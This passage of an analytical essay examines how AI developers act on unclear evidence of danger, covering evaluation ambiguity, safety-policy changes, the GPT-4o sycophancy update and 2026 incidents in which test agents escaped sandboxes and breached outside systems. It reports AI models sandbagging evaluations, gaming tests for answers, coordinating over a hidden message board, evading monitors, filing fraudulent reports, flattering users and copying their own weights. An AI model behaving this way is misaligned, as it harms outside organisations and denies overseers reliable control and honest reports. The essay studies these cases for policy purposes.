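These figures show how much the main result should change a company's estimate of the danger. Suppose a company thought there was a 10% chance that AI doubles a beginner's odds, and suppose the trial had a 5% chance of reporting an effect where none exists. Since the trial found no significant effect, the company should lower its estimate only to about 7%. If it had instead thought there was a 10% chance of a tripling, it should lower that estimate to about 3%. A company that acts when the chance of danger reaches 5% should therefore still act if it considers a doubling dangerous, but not if it worries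 only about a tripling. The company can't learn from the trial which of these increases is dangerous.

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. By then, the length of tasks that AI could complete had almost quadrupled if it was doubling every four months, or slightly more than doubled if it was doubling every seven. Participants also received new models during the trial, including Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

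Task length is only a rough guide, because a model that can write longer programs isn't necessarily better at helping a beginner grow cells. A company that ran its own trial would also learn the result before the public did. But the laboratory work alone took two months, and if developers release new models every few months, there will rarely be a completed trial of the newest one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep changing.

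### Why tests blur near the dangerous level

Anthropic says it reached a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risks. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't make a strong case that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but found that the results were still ambiguous and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

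In a made-up example, 95% of dangerous models pass a quick test, but so do 80% of capable but harmless models. A company that puts the chance of danger at 10% should lower its estimate to about 3% if the model fails, but raise it only to about 12% if it passes.

The ambiguity was convenient for Anthropic, which described it while replacing some of its earlier commitments with ones it considered more realistic. The Hong trial makes the explanation more credible because outside researchers also got inconclusive results, although an industry body provided some of the funding.

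Some sets of tests have become too easy to measure the best models. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a length of at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

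The top of METR's range is about six and a half times the bottom. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals almost 11 months of progress. If a company had promised to act when a model reached 30 hours, METR couldn't have told it whether Mythos had reached that threshold. METR is developing longer tasks, and says its existing ones could still identify a much more capable model.

Developers also can't assume that a model's score shows everything it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning text about whether the task was a test and whether it should do badly on purpose. Researchers had designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often it affects ordinary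 tests. Training against this behaviour has reduced but not eliminated it, and can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring instead.

Some of these weaknesses make models look more dangerous than they are. Models that did well on written biology tests gave the beginners in the laboratory less help than the researchers had expected, and some multiple-choice tests let models score well through shortcuts. A manager who wants to launch can therefore cite published research to argue that tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and a colleague who wants to wait can do the same to argue that the model may have underperformed.

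### The evidence dilemma

Governments must decide with even less information, because developers keep many test results private. This secrecy is one cause of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues also blame scientists' limited understanding of AI, commercial pressure to release products quickly, and institutions that adapt slowly. They don't recommend a particular policy.

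Their own work shows how quickly evidence can become out of date. They published their first report in January 2025 and released an update that October because they had decided annual reports were too slow. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in that time.

How much evidence governments should require before regulating AI has become a political argument. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the risks of advanced AI and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before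 adopting policies that commit them heavily.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make evidence harder to gather. Companies disclose information selectively, and lawyers advise them not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened.

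Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

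This distinction narrows the disagreement considerably. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues object that it didn't say what regulators should do. Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such calls, but it relies on cases where the danger proved real. Their complaint that five of the 17 researchers behind the article had undisclosed ties to companies is fair, but it doesn't refute the article's argument.

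Process rules also have limits. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registration negligible, which is reasonable if registration only means extra paperwork. Thorough risk assessments cost more, and a law requiring them will produce ambiguous results if the best available tests are ambiguous.

The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they create new kinds of regulation. The Hong trial measured something similar by comparing AI with the internet alone. Its results were consistent with both AI giving no help and AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success at a typical task. Anyone who wants to know the marginal risk before acting should expect similarly imprecise answers.

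Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that there is no past data to check estimates of AGI risk against. They are right about the data, but a decision doesn't always require a precise estimate. Suppose a decision-maker can say only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%. That range justifies acting under society's 0.3% threshold from the earlier example, but it doesn't settle the decision under the company's 10% threshold.

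Although this argument is about governments, companies can use the same distinction. A company may be right not to withdraw a product when it lacks evidence of danger, but it should still test the product, keep records and report accidents.

### Which dangers are likely to give repeated warnings?

Learning from small accidents works best when the harm is frequent, visible and limited. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity problems. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes mostly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The classification below is based on this difference in evidence and on the nature of each harm.

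| Danger | Are small warnings likely first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and abusive images made with AI | Yes | Many cases have already happened |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, but perhaps with a short lead time | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI |
| Weaker human skills and judgement | Yes, but they may be hard to interpret | The effects are gradual and hard to measure |
| Biological weapons | Perhaps not | Attempts are rare, and one success could be catastrophic |
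| Loss of control over AI | Uncertain | Laboratory examples exist, but stronger systems might conceal the signs |

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for defenders to see a trend. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study in which the share of known software flaws that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. But defenders may have little time to respond. The Decoder reports that after Claude Mythos appeared, the security company Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to have similar abilities within six months, then said that its timetable had "accelerated significantly". The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Frequent small attacks don't guarantee that a very large one will come later.

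Biological weapons are harder to learn about from experience, because if a weapon spreads from person to person, the first successful attack could be the disaster. This is an inference from how infectious diseases behave, since there is no record of AI-assisted attacks to study. Police might discover a failed attempt first, though, which would provide some warning.

Researchers may be able to see a dangerous ability growing even when the harm itself would come without warning. In the Hong trial, people with AI got further through the tasks, although they were no more likely to finish the core sequence. If researchers repeated the trial with newer models and recorded each step, they might see AI becoming more helpful before many beginners succeeded. That would give a company evidence to act on before an attack, provided it had decided in advance that such progress was enough to justify acting.

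Experts disagree most about the warnings that would come before a loss of control. In laboratory studies, AI models have disabled simulated oversight systems and copied what researchers had presented as the models' own weights to new servers. Models that do such things usually fail at something basic or get caught, according to Bengio and colleagues. That suggests clumsy versions will appear first and give people time to respond. But a system would need to conceal its actions to escape human control, and the better it became at this, the fewer warnings people would see. The 2026 break-ins show that AI agents can cause real incidents that people discover, but not how many incidents have gone undiscovered.

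## How have AI companies acted on test results that were unclear?

Frontier developers have released several models whose tests could neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability. In most of the cases they have announced, they added precautions before launch, which seems to contradict the claim that commercial companies wait for proof. But many of those precautions were fairly cheap, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to take the most expensive one.

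### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic was worried about a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. According to Anthropic, some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it under the ordinary protections.

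Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to install the stricter protections while it continued testing. The main protection was a set of filters, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt customers it had vetted.

Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" without giving a figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by its researchers, had reported that a research version of the filters needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. In January 2026 the company said that a redesigned version needed only about 1% more computing. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop such filters. The low cost in 2026 was therefore partly a result of its 2023 promise, and a developer that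 had promised nothing would have had to spend more to act.

Anthropic also loosened its security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The earlier text had explicitly excused the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and a company that expects to apply a standard soon has good reason to clarify it. But an outsider who checks only whether Anthropic kept its rule would miss that Anthropic had just loosened it.

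### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". A model with a High ability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical ability also needs them during development. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

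In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it rated the model High and applied the matching safeguards anyway. A filter picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model checked those for dangerous content. OpenAI announced the rating on launch day, so the public had no sign that the precaution had delayed the release. It did not publish what the safeguards cost.

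OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in February 2026. It again lacked definitive evidence that a model, this time its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out. It redirected some suspicious requests to an older model and offered verified security professionals wider access. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model at once, but other firms had to wait to build it into their own products, which probably cost OpenAI some sales.

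The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and accused OpenAI of omitting them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant this requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company can rate a model cautiously and still interpret narrowly what that rating requires it to do.

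### The uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

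OpenAI had therefore tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed the danger. If it had waited, its staff could have kept using Astra without those controls. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

These precautions were more expensive than the earlier ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some training that summer. But in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited both that incident and the Astra evidence when it explained its new safeguards. It is therefore hard to know whether the preliminary test results alone would have led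 OpenAI to take these precautions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had decided differently in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they couldn't point to a measured problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

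OpenAI considered holding back the update on the testers' impressions alone, but released it on Friday 25 April because users had responded well to it. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

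OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. A larger user trial probably wouldn't have prevented it, because people often enjoy flattery and more data of the same kind would have looked just as reassuring. The company had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then took users' approval as evidence that the model had no problem, even though that approval had helped to cause it.

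Much like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, the expert testers had an impression, while the people who wanted to go ahead had numbers. Nothing suggests that managers at OpenAI knew the update was harmful. But holding it back for another week or two would have done very little harm, since ChatGPT already had a working model. Days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to that model so quickly.

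Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user metrics looked good. That moved part of the burden of proof from the testers to the people who want to launch. Because the company could withdraw the update within days, the missed warning did less damage than it might have if the model's weights had been public.

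### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also covered the possibility that the required protections would not be ready in time. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. The version that took effect on 24 February removed this commitment, although Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

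The original plan had relied on the danger becoming obvious before the promise became very expensive to keep. When Anthropic wrote the policy, it recognised that it would probably struggle to meet some of the later requirements alone, such as stopping attackers who work for a state. It hoped that by the time those requirements applied, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help coordinate the response.

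Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, each a part of this hope that had failed. Its test results had stayed in a "zone of ambiguity", so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The strictest protections were also very hard for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the highest security level it defines is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

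The promise to pause mattered only if the protections weren't ready, so the difficulty of the protections is an odd reason to give it up unless pausing would itself do harm. Anthropic argues that it would, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's second-highest level, which the company no longer promises to reach on its own.

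Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will adopt stronger protections if other developers do too or if it has a clear lead over them. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

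Critics think Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it had begun to look expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that outsiders understood the old safety levels mainly as a way to bind the company. Anthropic would have to do what it had agreed, even against its interests, or at least admit that it hadn't. Now it has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it judges the strength of that argument itself. He believes a company that wants a result enough can always convince itself. In a companion post, thezvi asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and notes that many people had relied on them when making important decisions.

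Williams and Freund were less critical, although their first reaction was rather negative. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they consider an honest statement of its limits better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that it might have moved others to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release won't have the same effect.

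Anthropic changed the policy before it had declared that any model required the more expensive protections. This timing does not settle why it made the change, because a company that had honestly found a flaw in its rule would want to change the rule before it applied, and so would a company that wanted to avoid the expense. An internal document from before 2026 would be stronger evidence if it estimated the cost of a pause or showed that managers had always considered the promise conditional.

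### Rules that depend on rivals

The old promise had always had exceptions. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Williams and Freund found a footnote in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in arguing for government action.

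In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

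Both companies were prepared to weaken their protections in response to a rival, but they required different evidence. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's footnote could apply on a prediction that a rival would soon pass a threshold. If a company wants proof before it adds a precaution but will remove one on a forecast, the side arguing for caution bears the burden of proof in both decisions. Anthropic had done the opposite with Claude Opus 4, when it added protections without proof that they were needed, and it never announced that it had used the footnote.

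The requirement not to increase the overall risk may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Releasing an unprotected OpenAI model as well might raise the chance only to 11%, because most of the people who would misuse it can already use the rival's. OpenAI could call that increase small and weaken its safeguards, even though the same release would have created the whole 10% if it had come first. Any developer could make the same argument once another has gone first. Williams and Freund similarly think Anthropic's old footnote would have given the company a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

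OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's sets a minimum, but the least careful developer determines how high that minimum is. The requirement to announce the change publicly is more useful, because outsiders learn when and why OpenAI has lowered its standard. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises to go higher if others do, so it has nothing to announce if they don't. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective protections if they cost about the same, which could raise standards.

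It is unclear how long OpenAI's version will last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks, but according to Constantin, the company was rewriting it by August.

### Do companies act early only when it is cheap?

The cases differ both in what the precaution cost and in whether the company had a written rule about the danger.

| Model | Did a written rule cover the danger? | Did a precaution limit the launch? | Known cost of precaution |
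|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | No announced delay | "Moderate" extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | No announced delay | Not published |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Other firms had to wait to build it into products | Not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes, and it limited internal use too | About 20% more computing for monitoring, and paused work |
| GPT-4o update | No | OpenAI took no precaution | A short delay, if OpenAI had chosen one |

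Cost alone doesn't explain OpenAI's decisions. It released the GPT-4o update even though holding it back would have been one of the cheapest precautions in the table, and it took more expensive ones for Astra. A written rule seems to explain the difference at least as well as cost does. Weapons and hacking had named thresholds, and staff knew what they had to do when a model reached one. Flattery had neither a threshold nor a test, so the testers had to persuade their colleagues without a rule to cite. But with only five cases from two companies, we can't separate the effect of a rule from the effect of how serious the danger seemed. Managers probably saw a flattering chatbot as a much smaller problem than a biological weapon.

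Even if companies clearly acted early when precautions cost little, that wouldn't prove that profit had distorted their decisions. In the earlier illustrative case, the thresholds for holding back a model are 10% for the company and 0.3% for society. If a filter would prevent the same losses at a hundredth of the cost, the thresholds for using it would be 0.1% for the company and 0.003% for society. So an impartial decision-maker would also use the filter on much weaker evidence than it would need to hold back the model. The bias is the gap between the company's threshold and society's, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the estimates of danger that outsiders would need to measure it.

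Anthropic's change of policy is the best evidence that cost matters, because the company gave cost as part of its explanation. It kept the protections it had been able to provide "at reasonable costs" and stopped promising the ones it could not afford to provide alone. The company may also have honestly judged that pausing alone would achieve little. Even so, a single developer's promises are least dependable for the most expensive precautions, which may be the ones the worst dangers require.

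Some evidence suggests that companies sometimes accept expensive precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In November 2026, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required this. Amodei said the resulting setbacks had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei's essay, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

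Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, that was a gain of very roughly $90bn. Investors may have valued the caution, or expected rivals to slow down too. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Whatever the reason, a company can describe a precaution as costly while its shareholders become richer, so its description is weak evidence of what it gave up.

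Another difficulty is that companies choose which cases the public hears about. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to announce their precautionary ratings, because the announcements made them look careful. A developer that launched without any precaution after an unclear result would have little reason to say so. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after users had noticed the problem and the company had withdrawn the update.

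## What did AI companies change after their agents broke into real systems?

In the cases above, Anthropic and OpenAI had to act on ambiguous test results. OpenAI got much clearer evidence in July 2026, when its own AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into another company's computers. The break-in showed that agents could escape from a test and attack outsiders without anybody telling them to, though it didn't show that AI could cause a catastrophe. The companies' response is therefore a good test of whether clear evidence changes their conduct.

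### The break-ins

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed-off computer environments meant to keep models off the internet. In July, agents taking one of these tests got out, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers, including answers to many problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some agents described the attack as probably unauthorised in their reasoning text but carried on, while a few declined to take part.

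Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI then searched roughly 50 petabytes of its records for similar cases, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found. In another case, agents had entered Australia's national health data portal in June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed this, according to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye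 yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a later filing, the company counted four models that had reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access to a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or work together, whereas OpenAI's agents had done a good deal of both. Axios reports that Meta's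 models also hacked real systems during testing, and Google had test incidents too.

| Event | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When the public heard | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Some tool use at once, some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
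| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian health portal | June | Unclear | Later, from the prime minister | No separate pause known |
| An OpenAI agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | After 6 October | No separate pause known |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | About 20 September | About 20 September | By 25 September | Training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days |
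| Anthropic's models reach outside systems during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Outside hacking tests for about a month, and riskier training for several weeks or longer |

### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In May its agents began using an internal software service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

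OpenAI got the June alert two weeks before the break-in. When the next serious alert came in July, it began stopping the tests the same day, so it could have acted on the June alert in time but didn't.

This missed alarm looks like a case of information getting lost inside a large company, and profit doesn't obviously explain it. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board, although responders had found it a week earlier. The people who let the test continue were on-call staff, and there is no sign that they weighed the cost of a delay against the risk.

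OpenAI's decision about what to monitor is harder to excuse. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The models also ran without the protections that customers' versions have. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary setup could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

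A critic could say that OpenAI protected its paid products while neglecting tests that earn no money. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including some training and its staff's use of frontier models. Hacking tests also need looser protections, because a model that refuses every task reveals little about what it can do. But that need justifies the missing filters better than the missing monitors, since a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't hide a model's abilities.

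When OpenAI reviewed its training data, it found another warning that nobody had read. Agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected the same thing in a September essay. If the program that scores a task doesn't detect the cheating, the agent still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat next time, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report.

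Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* reports that five people told Reuters employees had also raised security worries for years, including with OpenAI's executives and board. One worry was that staff didn't check some internal software tools carefully enough. OpenAI says it reviews those tools regularly and protects its most sensitive projects separately. The complaints were mostly about people stealing secrets, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning about its agents.

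Anthropic seems to have had less warning. It says its pre-release audits didn't show that its models would misbehave this severely, and that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance is still difficult.

The right response to an alert depends on how many such alerts are serious, so the June decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If stopping a test costs $200,000 and a break-in costs everyone involved a total of $20m, stopping is worthwhile when more than one alert in 100 would lead to a break-in. If only one in 1,000 would, OpenAI would spend $200m on stopped tests for every $20m break-in it prevented.

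OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to stop the test, and the new rule shifts it to whoever wants to continue. This will cause more unnecessary pauses, but a pause of a few hours does little harm.

### What stopped, and what has started again

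OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research systems. It then checked each project before letting it resume. Later, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for good results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

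About three weeks after that run began, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused again for 11 days and told the public by 25 September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said the agents had found no easy route that also hid their activity from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

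The second pause suggests that the first was too short. In August, OpenAI had strengthened its research systems, tested them by attacking them, and judged them good enough to continue. A more demanding search in September still turned up ways to get out of those systems.

It is also hard to tell whether the second pause was long enough. On 6 October, a model whose job was to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about the results of an evaluation, according to Financiarul. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports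 that they hadn't verified the fixes.

In November, OpenAI said it now believed the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal use of its models with tools, and says its new requirements slow down releases.

Anthropic paused less of its work. It halted hacking tests by outside partners on its unreleased models, then resumed them roughly a month later with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). It also paused the reinforcement learning environments that it considered riskier. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still awaited manual review by staff, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The training pause probably mattered more to its business, because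 a company can keep improving a model while hacking tests are on hold. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had said earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

### Did the companies move only after real harm?

Events at OpenAI between May and July support this reading well. Its staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the tests continued. The company paused training only after the agents had attacked outsiders and the victim had gone to the police. It found several June incidents only in August or September, because it hadn't looked for them earlier.

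Other decisions don't fit so well. OpenAI had already paused one deployment of a model to its own staff before July. Starting in early April, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Gizmodo. Around then, it also said it wouldn't release its Mythos model publicly because of the hacking risk. Both steps came months before Anthropic disclosed any break-in. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

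The best evidence that the events of July led OpenAI to act on less proof of danger is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI acted on those results without waiting for the model to attack anyone, whereas in June it had let a test continue even though agents were already misbehaving.

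A damaging incident may have made similar signs look more alarming, as some near misses did in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues. But the two decisions weren't equally difficult, because executives decided about GPT-6.1 Astra after weeks of bad publicity, while on-call staff had to judge the June alert quickly. By the time of the Astra decision, Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had told it to preserve documents. OpenAI may have become more worried about the danger or about the cost of another incident, and either would make it act sooner under the threshold formula.

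OpenAI also became faster at disclosing incidents. It published the June wallet incident more than three months after it happened, but the public heard about the September escape within about five days. Sözcü reports that on 16 September the company had promised to be open about its agents' behaviour even when it didn't yet know how serious a case was. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since OpenAI couldn't disclose the June incidents before it found them.

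### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no monetary figure. Its two training pauses totaled 25 days. In August it also moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work, according to a single unnamed source in the Mediafax report. OpenAI accepted these disruptions within weeks of the break-in, while DuPont took years to act on much of its evidence about CFCs.

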